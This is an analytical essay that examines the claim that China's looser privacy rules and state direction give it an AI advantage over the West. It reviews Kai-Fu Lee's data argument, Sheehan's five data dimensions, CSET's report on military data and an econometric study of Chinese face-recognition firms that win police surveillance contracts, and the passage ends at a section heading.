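# The AI race with China and the claim that privacy rules hold the West back

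## The argument and the terms it uses

The race narrative is the common description of artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race between China and the United States, or between China and the West as a whole, that one side will win. Since about 2017, technology executives and US defence officials have added that China will overtake the West in AI because an authoritarian state can collect data on its citizens without the limits that democracies accept, and can send money and talent wherever its leaders choose. They also argue that whoever first builds AI that surpasses human beings will dominate everyone else, so the West cannot risk restraining itself.

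*Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race*, a June 2019 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo, gives a short version of the argument, which it rejects. In this version, China feeds the data it gathers from its people into its AI systems, Western countries cannot or will not gather as much from theirs, and China goes on to dominate the next century. State funding plays no part in this version, while other versions leave out data.

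### The steps

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems get better as they learn from more data, so a developer with more data can build a better system.
2. China has more useful data for AI, because its state and its firms collect it more freely. This is the data claim.
3. Privacy law stops Western developers from collecting on the same scale and so puts them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. This is the privacy claim.
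4. The Chinese government can allocate money, talent and computing power centrally, which gives China a further advantage. This is the state-direction claim.
5. The first country with superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, gains decisive and lasting power over the others. This is the dominance claim.
6. The West should therefore loosen its restraints, or speed up, or at the very least not slow down.

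Hardly anyone states all six steps at once. In 2022 Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive while the country was in a global race with China over AI. He stated the privacy claim and took most of the other steps for granted. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, recorded his remark in 2023. It also found executives and lobbyists using the same reasoning against antitrust law. In 2019, for example, Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies.

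The state-direction claim starts from real differences in how the two governments work, though these differences alone don't show that China's approach produces better AI. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that covers the period up to May 2026, describes a Chinese state that steers investment in infrastructure and research, partly through firms in which it holds shares. Its main instrument is the Five-Year Plan. The current plan, for 2026 to 2030, binds government bodies across the country, and the projects it names get central funds first. In the United States, according to the survey, a few large private companies set the course, and the government works with them through contracts and grants.

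### How the steps depend on one another

The data claim and the privacy claim sound alike, but either can be true without the other. China might have more useful data simply because over a billion people there shop, pay and chat through a small number of phone apps. In that case, Europe could repeal all its privacy laws and still not gather a comparable amount. The privacy claim could be true even if Chinese developers had no better data than anyone else, because a European start-up might still lose money and months to privacy compliance that its Chinese rival escapes.

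Neither claim about data matters much unless more data improves the AI in question. More data may help some kinds of system but not others, and the data that helps may be a kind that privacy law barely affects.

The state-direction claim does not depend on the claims about data. A person could reject those claims and still expect China to win because its government can tell state-owned firms and provinces to build data centres. But that is no reason to weaken privacy law. At most, it supports more public spending or more coordination in the West.

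The dominance claim makes the argument urgent. It implies that a country that fell behind in AI could never catch up, whereas one that fell behind in cars or shipbuilding would lose money but could still recover. If so, almost any restraint begins to look too risky. People who make the dominance claim usually have in mind something like what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that would let its holder achieve complete world domination.

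The dominance claim does not require that China be ahead or have any special advantage. People who think the United States leads but fear losing that lead can make it too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay in favour of "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. But he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of their authoritarian rivals, since a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects overtake them. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the passage and reports that none of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the underlying intuition that if the United States slows, China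 carries on at about the same speed until it is in front. The article disputes this intuition, but the intuition is what turns the dominance claim into advice against slowing down, and it involves no premise about surveillance or privacy.

Qian calls the whole collection of such reasons the "but China" bundle and divides it into two parts. One part covers the inputs to AI (data, talent, electricity), and the other covers its outputs, such as commercial use and diffusion, the spread of the technology through an economy. Keeping these reasons separate is useful because someone who gives up one can move to the next without changing the conclusion.

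The advice to loosen restraints depends on two assumptions beyond the dominance claim. The first is that loosening them would speed up Western developers enough to change who wins the race. The second is the value judgement that the gain is worth more than whatever the restraints protect.

### Training data, compute and frontier models

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives the model an example from the training data (the text, images, video or records from which it learns), scores the model's output, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next output will score better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The Schneier on Security essay uses the example of face recognition. One layer of the model comes to respond to changes of colour that mark an edge, and the next combines edges into shapes, such as round eyes inside an oval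 face. The training data for such a system consists of pictures of faces.

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, learns mostly from text. In the first stage, pre-training, it learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of writing. In a later stage, post-training, developers make it useful with smaller, more specialised material, such as example answers, human ratings and programming tasks that a computer can check. So "more data" might mean more faces, more prose or more worked problems, and a country can have plenty of one but little of another.

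Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, above all those of the American company Nvidia, which work together by the thousand in data centres. Developers need chips to train a model on data, and each extra example requires more calculation. As ChinaTalk explains, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A developer with half its rival's chips is therefore behind, but by much less than half. US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, limit its access to compute but not to data.

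A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can drop out of the frontier within months as better ones appear. Most comparisons between Chinese and American AI are of frontier models, but the dominance claim is about superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, falls between the two. A lead in this year's frontier models predicts who will first have superhuman AI only if the leader keeps that lead until then.

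### Kinds of data

The argument involves at least four kinds of data, and different laws govern them. People who make the argument tend to speak of "data" as if it were all one kind.

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a face, a medical record, a list of purchases or the places a phone has been. Privacy laws cover this kind of data, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, and China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021. It is also what most people picture when they hear that China has more data. According to the Schneier on Security essay, Chinese internet companies in 2019 gathered much the same information as American ones but shared it with the government, which could easily combine it with its own records because most services required a national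 identity number.

Public text is anything that anyone can read on the open web, such as encyclopaedia entries, forum threads and computer code. Copyrighted text belongs to an author or publisher, and the legal question is whether a developer needs permission to use it or owes payment for it, which is separate from privacy. Much public text is also copyrighted, because copyright usually arises as soon as somebody writes something down, and putting the text online does not end it.

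Industrial data comes from machines and processes, such as vibration readings from a turbine, defect rates on a production line, or the fuel use of a fleet of lorries. Much of it is not about individuals. Companies protect it as a trade secret or by contract, and a developer who wants it normally needs an agreement with the owner.

The same item of data can belong to several categories. A newspaper interview with a cancer patient is public text, but the publisher holds the copyright and the interview contains sensitive personal data. Street-camera footage is useful for face recognition and turbine readings for predicting breakdowns, while a chatbot learns to write from prose. The police, a payment company and a chat platform each hold their own records, and a laboratory building a language model may not be able to use any of them. Anyone making the data claim therefore needs to specify which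 data Chinese developers can actually get and what sort of AI it improves.

### "The West" and "ahead"

"The West" covers jurisdictions with very different privacy rules. The European Union has the GDPR. The United States, home of the leading Western AI companies, had no general federal privacy law in 2023, when the AI Now Institute called it a global outlier. Britain, Canada and Japan, which people sometimes include in the West, have their own laws. An advocate who cites the burdens of European privacy law to argue that America will lose to China needs to explain how European law affects America's position.

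"Ahead" is even less precise. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race but China might've found a shortcut* (2026) lists five measures that researchers compare: model test scores, access to chips, talent, investment, and adoption in the wider economy. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, an April 2026 article on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, put the United States ahead on top models and private investment, and China ahead on research papers, patents and industrial robots. Jernite and colleagues warn against judging either country by the other's measures, because the two have been pursuing different industrial strategies.

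Even measures of a single thing, such as use, can give opposite results. In early December 2026, Chinese laboratories' models produced 73 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models, and American models produced 19 per cent, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, which relays a CNBC report. Yet American models had 81 per cent of the market in app downloads in the third quarter of that year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers, who watch prices closely, while the download figures reflect the general public.

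Being ahead in military strength is different again, and much harder to observe. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, a *New York Times* report, write that both governments regard AI as decisive for gaining a military, technological and economic advantage. No public ranking compares countries' military strength in AI. A country might have the best model but be slow to use it in weapons or planning, while a rival does a great deal with a weaker one. The dominance claim is ultimately about military strength, though the evidence people offer for it is nearly always about models.

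American companies had the leading AI models in late November 2026. The best publicly available one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, and the best Chinese one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and its publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026), had revised it in October. Another American model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first on the website Arena, which ranks models by blind user votes, and the highest Chinese entry ranked 22nd, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. In September, Volz and Metz reported that Western estimates usually put the American lead at around six months.

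## 2017–2018: How the claim of a Chinese data advantage spread

### The plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The table below summarizes these goals from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy. The plan gives separate figures for the core AI industry and the related industries that AI would help to grow.

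| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI technology and its uses | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and uses, as its primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

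*China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard days after the release, converted the core industry's 2025 target to $59 billion a year.

The plan gives data a modest place among China's strengths. One sentence says that "massive data resources", growing technical skill, huge demand and an open market together form China's "unique advantage". The plan doesn't attribute that advantage to loose privacy rules, and it lists violations of personal privacy among the risks of AI. The next paragraph acknowledges that China lacked major original results in theory and algorithms, high-end chips and enough top researchers. The plan also promises to use the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on large projects, though it leaves companies the main role in choosing technologies and developing products. The industry ministry followed with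 a three-year action plan that set more concrete measures of progress up to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) is the English version of that action plan.

### How outsiders read it

The translators published their English text on 1 August with a commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), in which they wrote separate parts and disagreed about how much the plan mattered. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared the plan to a Christmas wish list, with little about how to reach the goals other than spending money. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan as a ploy for world domination, because China's leaders were thinking mostly about domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought a science ministry that was losing influence had helped shape the plan. They expected private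 companies to lead, since those companies were building up the data and could pay for the best people.

Before the data claim became popular, Triolo and Webster also objected that much of the data behind AI is specific to a language, culture or place. A Chinese company might build the world's best software for understanding Chinese and still be unable to sell it for use in any other language.

Elsa Kania, who wrote the third part, took the plan most seriously. She described a detailed agenda with significant funding, thought China might surpass the United States, and drew attention to the planned exchange of AI advances between civilian and military users. Her view matched an existing worry in Washington, where Chinese investment in Silicon Valley AI start-ups had prompted a debate about expanding the government's powers to review foreign deals. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, who then chaired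 both Google's parent company and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, told a Washington conference that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. The plan had set targets for those three years, which Schmidt presented as a forecast. The translation also reached military readers through a US Air Force reissue, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*.

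Many accounts of the plan begin with AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese teenager who was then the world's best player. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, called these matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. In *Excerpt*, a passage from his book *AI Superpowers* that the Canadian broadcaster TVO reprinted, he puts the Chinese audience for the 2016 match at more than 280 million and notes that the government's plan came less than two months after Ke's defeat.

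The plan mentions an earlier three-year programme for AI, so official interest did not begin with Ke's defeat, though the timing is suggestive. AlphaGo probably did more to popularise AI among investors, students and officials than to start the policy. It was also poor evidence for a Chinese data advantage, because it improved largely by playing against itself, and in October 2017 DeepMind published a version that learned without any human games.

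On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. The remark was not about data or privacy, but it put the claim about dominance in a form that was easy to repeat, and it raised the stakes well above a target for industrial output.

### Kai-Fu Lee's argument

The fullest statement of the data claim appeared in Lee's *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018. He had worked on AI since his student days, developed products at Apple, Microsoft and Google, and run Google's Chinese business until 2009. He also had money at stake. In *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a Council on Foreign Relations transcript of a talk about the book, he says that his firm, Sinovation Ventures, invested almost exclusively in China and that AI was its largest area.

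Lee argued that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, was the only real breakthrough in sixty-two years of AI research, and that it was by then about ten years old. He told IEEE Spectrum in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that a discovery no longer gave its maker a huge edge, because many practitioners knew the algorithms well. In his view, AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which companies applied a known method to one task after another. He said in Fortune's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018) that the race was about "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better".

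He argued that implementing AI depends more on data than on brilliance, so a company that wants better AI should get more data if it can, rather than hire three brilliant scientists. Lee (2020), in the lecture slides *The Era of AI*, draws the process as a loop. More data makes a better product, and a better product brings in more users and more revenue. The users produce more data, and the revenue pays for more scientists and machines. On this view, a country needs many competent engineers and only a few geniuses. Lee estimated that Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among the world's top thousand or so experts, but that China had more of the next hundred thousand and far more of the million below them.

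Implementation also rewards a certain kind of entrepreneur. Lee described Chinese founders as gladiators who copied, worked punishing hours and kept adding features until they had beaten everyone else. They had money behind them, since according to Lee Chinese investors provided 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than American investors for the first time. And they had a government he called "techno-utilitarian", meaning that it let new technology out first and corrected the problems afterwards. (That is a different point from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion, also from 2018, that AI may favour states that process data centrally.)

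The last step in the argument is that China has more data. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee divided this advantage into breadth and depth. He said a Chinese app had three to four times as many users as an American one and collected three to four times as much data about each of them, because people in China used their phones to pay for meals, hire bicycles and settle their taxes. He concluded that a Chinese company with equal skill and funding would probably collect ten times as much data "and therefore build better AI".

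Lee estimated the tenfold figure on stage. Multiplying his ranges gives a figure between nine and sixteen, and he cited no measurement for either range. His slides give multiples that vary more widely, from 3 to 300, for things such as mobile internet users, food deliveries and shared bicycle rides. These are measures of activity, and records of bicycle rides are no use for training a program to recognise speech.

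IEEE Spectrum asked Lee whether the Chinese internet company Tencent really had more data than Google. Lee conceded that Google probably had more users, because it operated worldwide, but said that uniform data from people with one language and culture could be worth more than scattered data, since what Google learned in Estonia might not help it in India. Tencent also had data on more of each person's life. Its app WeChat combined the functions of Facebook, PayPal, Uber and a dozen other American services, and took up half of the average Chinese user's time online.

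Reviewers and reporters repeated the slogan more readily than the qualifications. Fortune's review of the book (2018) called China's data advantage "overwhelming". NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* repeated Lee's comparison of China to a Saudi Arabia of data and his prediction that it could pass the United States in as few as two years, though in his own slides he allowed five years for China to catch up.

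His more detailed forecasts were less dramatic. In June 2018, in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he went through four types of AI:

- In internet AI, such as targeted advertising, the United States led and Chinese companies were catching up because they had more data.
- In business AI, for banks, insurers and hospitals, he gave the United States a substantial lead for five years or longer, because most of the relevant Chinese data was not yet fully digitised or organised. Healthcare was a possible exception.
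- In perception AI, which uses cameras and other sensors, he expected China to lead.
- In robots and self-driving vehicles he put the odds at even.

Lee's argument depended on the assumption that no other breakthrough as important as deep learning would come soon, which he told the Council on Foreign Relations "may very well be wrong". If one did come, he expected the United States to lead.

Lee also did not accept the dominance claim. He was fairly confident that AI would not reach human intelligence within twenty years, saw no engineering evidence that machines would take over, and wrote in his slides that AI is electricity and not a nuclear weapon. According to IEEE Spectrum, he tells readers of his book not to waste time worrying about which country will win, because the real crisis will be the loss of jobs. People who combined Lee's claim about data with Putin's claim about ruling the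 world were joining two views that are hard to reconcile, that AI is a pattern-recogniser that gets a little better with each customer and that it is a source of total power.

### Why the argument fitted the AI of 2018

Most of the commercially successful AI of the time learned from labelled examples. A label is the right answer for an example, such as the name that goes with a face or the transcript of a recording. Users often provided labels without knowing it. When somebody clicked on an advertisement or a search result, the company learned that it had guessed well.

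One example was a lending app backed by Lee's firm, which took information from an applicant's phone and decided on a loan in about two seconds. The company later adjusted the model based on whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. With enough examples, the model could find patterns that no loan officer would look for, such as a slight correlation between a phone's battery level and the likelihood of repayment. A lender with four million past loans had more data to learn from than a lender with one million, and a newcomer with a better algorithm but no customers had almost no data to learn from.

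Much of this material was personal data, which companies collected from their users and could not replace with downloads from the open web. So it was reasonable to think that, for this sort of AI, a country with many heavy users of a few apps would do well and a law requiring consent might hinder developers. Lee also cited results, saying that the world's most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, computer vision, face recognition and drones were all Chinese. But valuations reflect the size of the home market and investor sentiment as well as the quality of the technology, and Lee said in the same answer that China was still substantially behind on technology.

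His explanation also relied mainly on shopping, payments and chat. State surveillance played little part in it, though it was central to later versions of the data claim. He thought Chinese users' willingness to give up some privacy made data easier to collect, and he told the American Chamber of Commerce in China that more Americans than Chinese would object to cameras in shopping malls. But he also said that Chinese consumers were starting to ask for privacy and that China already treated selling personal data as a crime.

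### Privacy in the spring of 2018

On 26 March 2018, Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, told the China Development Forum in Beijing that Chinese people were more open, or less sensitive, about privacy. Sixth Tone's *Are Chinese People 'Less Sensitive' About Privacy?* (2018) reported the next day that he said they would trade privacy for safety and convenience, and that the quotation caused an uproar online. According to MIT Technology Review's *China's citizens do care about their data privacy, actually*, he added that "we can make more use of that data".

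The South China Morning Post reported that users called Li's remark "shameless", wrote that they were not willing, or objected that companies forced them to hand over their data. Even state media took up the complaint. *Permission denied?*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, quoted a user who asked who had told Li that people were willing. *Online trade of users' privacy for convenience too one-sided* (2018), a Beijing News comment carried by the state-run newspaper China Daily, complained about Baidu's use of search histories to choose advertisements. Yang's *How much do Chinese people care about privacy?* (2018) noted that the anger came while the Communist Party was planning new surveillance projects.

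MIT Technology Review also cited an Internet Society of China figure that 54 per cent of the country's internet users considered problems with breaches of personal data "severe". A survey answer and a wave of online comments can't establish what most Chinese people would accept, but they make it hard to treat Li's generalisation as a fact about the national character. They don't undermine the claim of a data advantage, because a company gets the same records whether its customers are happy to share them or have no choice. They do weaken the explanation that people share willingly. If people hand over data because the law and the market leave them no alternative, a change in the law could reduce the supply.

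Two weeks after Li spoke, Mark Zuckerberg made the privacy claim before the US Senate. Facebook's chief executive was testifying on 10 April 2018 about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch warned against over-regulation and asked which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to the rush transcript in CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg proposed simple explanations of how companies use data, complete control for users, and room for innovation. He used face recognition to illustrate the last of these. Companies should obtain special consent for such a sensitive feature, he said, but the law still had to let American companies innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors and others around the world".

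VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* took this as a warning that a crackdown on face recognition could stifle innovation. The warning was narrower than a case against privacy law, since Zuckerberg also accepted a consent requirement. Elsewhere in the hearing, according to CNN (2018), he said that Facebook would introduce the GDPR's consent rules and its special controls on face recognition worldwide, whatever Congress decided. He evidently did not expect those rules to ruin the company. He named no Chinese competitor and gave no example of a product that American firms had lost to one. Face recognition was still a good example for his purpose, because such systems do learn from personal data.

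Forecasts about the GDPR appeared in the same months. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in March that the law would put European companies at a disadvantage to North American and Asian ones. It objected, among other things, to the law's requirement for human review of important automated decisions and its limits on reusing data collected for another purpose. American companies were among the expected winners, so the forecast gave no reason to think that the West as a whole would lose to China.

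Lee did compare the United States with China a few weeks later, in his prediction for perception AI. He expected Americans to be cautious about cameras that recognise returning customers or count pupils in a classroom, and Chinese citizens to accept them in return for convenience and security. He linked this difference to a Western tendency to debate privacy, security and bias before adopting new technology, while China went "full speed ahead". His forecast therefore relied on the same belief about Chinese attitudes that had caused Robin Li so much trouble in March.

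Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that the GDPR was "obviously the wrong answer", though he was glad that Europe had tried, because other countries could learn from the failure. He called the law "too simple a knob". He said that, as a cancer patient in remission, he would gladly donate all his medical records to help others, but he did not want anyone to share photographs of his family. This is a complaint that the law treats different kinds of personal data too much alike, and a better-designed privacy law could address it.

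## 2019–2023: What data China has, and what surveillance data did for facial recognition

### Sheehan's five dimensions

Kai-Fu Lee worked out China's advantage by multiplying the number of users by the amount of data about each one. In *Much Ado About Data* (July 2019), Matt Sheehan of the think tank MacroPolo argued that this left out too much. He compared data with labour. A country may have plenty of workers, but its economy also depends on their skills and on whether they can move to where the jobs are. Sheehan divided data into five dimensions and judged which country had the advantage in each.

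| Dimension | Meaning | Sheehan's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users the data comes from | Even |
| Depth | How many sides of each user's behaviour the data covers | China ahead |
| Quality | How accurate the data is, and how well organised | United States ahead |
| Diversity | How varied the people in the data are | United States ahead |
| Access | How easily companies and officials can obtain data, above all from public places | China ahead |

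The tie on quantity contradicts the most familiar part of the data claim, that China has more data. With 800 million internet users in China, a company could grow quickly at home, but very few Chinese companies had won users abroad. WeChat had levelled off at 1.1 billion users, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide.

On depth, Sheehan agreed with Lee that Chinese apps captured much more of people's offline lives. American companies knew what people searched for and "liked" but knew less about what they did offline. This kind of data is most useful for recommending things to the person it came from.

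To explain why data quality matters, Sheehan imagined a program that predicts days of severe smog from past pollution records. If the records are wrong, the program learns false patterns, and he thought such errors were common in both public and private Chinese data. American hospitals, companies and government offices had also made far more of their records machine-readable than their Chinese counterparts had. Lee had made the same point about business AI.

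Diversity of data matters when a company wants to sell abroad. Sheehan expected a face-recognition program trained on a billion Chinese faces to work very well in China but thought it might struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. But he also thought Chinese companies' deep data on both the rich of Shanghai and the farmers of Guizhou might help them in other developing countries.

China's advantage in access to data came mainly from cameras. City governments gave companies such as Alibaba data from traffic and security cameras, and face-recognition start-ups worked with the police on a national surveillance system that also tracked the Uighur minority. American cities were then starting to ban facial recognition. Sheehan thought people overestimated what China could do, though. Many of the cameras had no AI, and many of those that did could not store their data properly or pass it on to a larger system.

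Sheehan called his judgements relatively subjective and asked readers to suggest ways of measuring each dimension. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage* described the paper as more of a framework than quantitative research. Sheehan also did not weight the dimensions, so adding them up would not identify a winner. The framework is more useful for assessing what data a particular product needs. For example, a company that recommends restaurants in Shanghai needs depth, while one that sells translation software in forty countries needs diversity and does not need street camera footage.

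He also expected the balance to shift. TikTok was winning users abroad for a Chinese company, and Apple's payment service was giving an American company more information about what people did offline. But he thought a change in technique could matter more than either. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games by generating its own training data. If that approach worked widely, chips and researchers would become more valuable and user data less so.

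### Data for weapons

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, considers the same question for military AI. It accepts that the Chinese government appears to have vast quantities of data, including data from private companies, and examines whether this would help China build AI-enabled weapons faster than the United States.

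The report concludes that commercial data is unlikely to give China an advantage in military operations. A military system needs data from the environment in which it will work, and there is little scope for transferring commercial data, or models trained on it, to military tasks. Records of lunch orders in Shenzhen, for example, would not help a program spot a tank under trees. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the report by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that China can requisition commercial data for its armed forces and that the US government cannot. This power helps China only if the data suits the military task.

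The report also proposes a better test than total data, namely which country first reaches the "experimentation phase" for each application. Developers reach this phase once they have stored, cleaned and labelled the data and prepared it for training a model. A country with less raw data can get there first if it has done more of this work. In CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*, the centre's director, Jason Matheny, stated the underlying objection, that data is not "a general-purpose resource".

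The Chinese army seems to have its own difficulties with data. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a later study of Chinese experts' writings, found that they worried about how the army collects, manages and analyses military data, and about its high-end sensors. Experts who want larger budgets have a reason to stress shortcomings, so their worries don't prove that China is behind. But they do suggest that a country can have abundant consumer data and still be short of the data its armed forces need, which weakens the case for using WeChat's records as evidence about future military power.

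### How police data can help a company sell to shops

Face recognition is a much better case for the data claim, because the footage police collect closely resembles the data commercial products need. The strongest evidence for any version of the claim is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which examined whether Chinese face-recognition companies that work for the police go on to develop more software for ordinary businesses.

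In the proposed mechanism, a city police department hires a company to analyse its surveillance video. The company gets access to street footage, and perhaps to photographs with names attached, and uses them to train an algorithm that matches faces across cameras. It can then use that data or algorithm to make software that follows shoppers around a store. One contract in the study, signed in Heilongjiang province in August 2018, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that government data was the biggest source of data for companies like his.

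The economists express this as a simple model with one equation for commercial software and one for government software:

q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g; X, C)

Here q_c and q_g are the amounts of commercial and government software that the company produces. The company's data is made up of government data, d_g, and private data, d_p. Other inputs that serve both kinds of software, such as tools for managing large datasets, are s, while n_c and n_g are inputs that can serve only one at a time, such as engineers' working hours. X describes the company, and C describes everything about the contract except the data.

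Government data appears in both equations because a company can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for the police and for a shop. The model is the same whether the company keeps the footage or only the algorithm. But an engineer working on police software cannot work on software for shops at the same time. More government data improves the company's algorithms and may teach its staff to handle large datasets, but the contract can also draw engineers away from commercial work, and the company may use the government's data in place of its own. In theory the net effect on commercial software could be positive, zero or negative, so the economists had to measure it.

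### What the economists compared

They used a commercial database of Chinese firms to identify 7,837 that produced face-recognition AI. They compared these firms against nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, which the finance ministry had published, and found 28,023 contracts in which a public security agency had hired at least one of them. Public security agencies include the police, border control and the offices responsible for suppressing unrest. In all, 1,095 of the firms had won a contract.

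The economists measured the firms' output by counting new programs and major upgrades, which Chinese companies have to register with the industry ministry. To check the register, they looked up the 103 releases listed in the share prospectus of Megvii, a large face-recognition company, and found all of them. To separate commercial software from government software, they labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to classify the rest using their descriptions.

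No public record shows how much footage each company received, so the economists used the number of cameras as a substitute. They used 5,837 local government contracts for surveillance cameras to calculate how many high-resolution cameras each prefecture (the level of local government below the province) had bought per resident. They called a public security agency's contract "data-rich" if its prefecture had above-median camera capacity when the contract was awarded, and "data-scarce" if capacity was below the median. They counted cameras per person because a dense network captures the same faces many times, and repeated views of a face make better training data.

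Their method, triple differences, uses variation over time, between companies, and between kinds of contract. They compared each company's output before and after its first contract, allowing for changes that affected every company in the same half-year, such as a new national AI policy. Then they compared the increase among companies with data-rich contracts with the increase among those with data-scarce ones. Any police contract brings money, reputation and contacts. If these benefits are similar in both groups, they cancel out, and the remaining difference is the effect of the additional data. Of the companies whose first contract came from a public security agency, 387 had data-rich contracts and 532 had data-scarce ones.

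After one year, the companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.0 more commercial products than those with data-scarce contracts. After three years the difference was about 1.9 products, equal to 20.2 per cent of what the companies had produced before the contract. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. The estimates in between are less steady. At eighteen months the difference was about 0.5 products and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

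Output of government software also rose, by 2.9 more products over three years than in the data-scarce group, or 51.9 per cent, so the companies evidently did not produce more commercial software by making less for the government.

Firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 additional commercial products over the same three years, after allowing for general growth in the industry. The increase for the data-rich group was 7.7 products, so on these figures its extra data accounts for about a quarter of that increase. But a data-scarce contract still provides some data, so the full contribution of police data could be larger than the study's estimate.

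### The rival explanations

On average, companies that won data-rich police contracts were older than those that won data-scarce ones, had more capital ($35.3 million against $19.9 million) and had already produced more software (27.4 products against 21.2). Perhaps they were better companies that would have pulled ahead anyway.

Beraja and colleagues reply that the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. One would expect it to have diverged if the data-rich group had already been improving faster. The result also held when they allowed companies to grow at different rates according to their age, capital, earlier investment and past output.

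The estimate barely changed when the economists accounted for the contract's value, local income and the wording of the tasks. They checked these because places with many cameras may be richer, pay more, set different tasks or offer a better local market, which might also explain the difference. To test for reputation, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary, since another contract adds little new evidence of the parent's quality. These subsidiaries still gained from data-rich contracts. The effect also persisted in two tests for political connections, one excluding contracts with Beijing and Shanghai and the other excluding all contracts in a company's home province.

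A possible weak point is the sorting of products into commercial and government software, because the neural network that did it chose the right kind of customer only about 72 per cent of the time in tests. If it often mistook police software for commercial software, some of the apparent commercial gain could actually be police software. The authors say the network was very accurate in recognising government software and applied the commercial label conservatively. They also got the same result when they counted only products it had classified with greater confidence. This makes misclassification less likely to explain the finding, though higher original accuracy would be more reassuring.

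The economists also tried to find out whether companies benefited from the data itself or only from the experience of handling it. Companies with data-rich contracts did produce more software for storing and transmitting data, which suggests they were learning to manage large datasets. But when the economists accounted for how much each company stood to gain from such learning, the effect of these contracts on commercial AI software hardly changed. They conclude that a substantial part of the benefit comes directly from the data or from algorithms trained on it.

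The study makes a good case that police data helped these companies, but it infers this from where the cameras were. The economists could not see which files a company received, whether it kept them, or which products it trained on them.

### Unrest and the demand for face recognition

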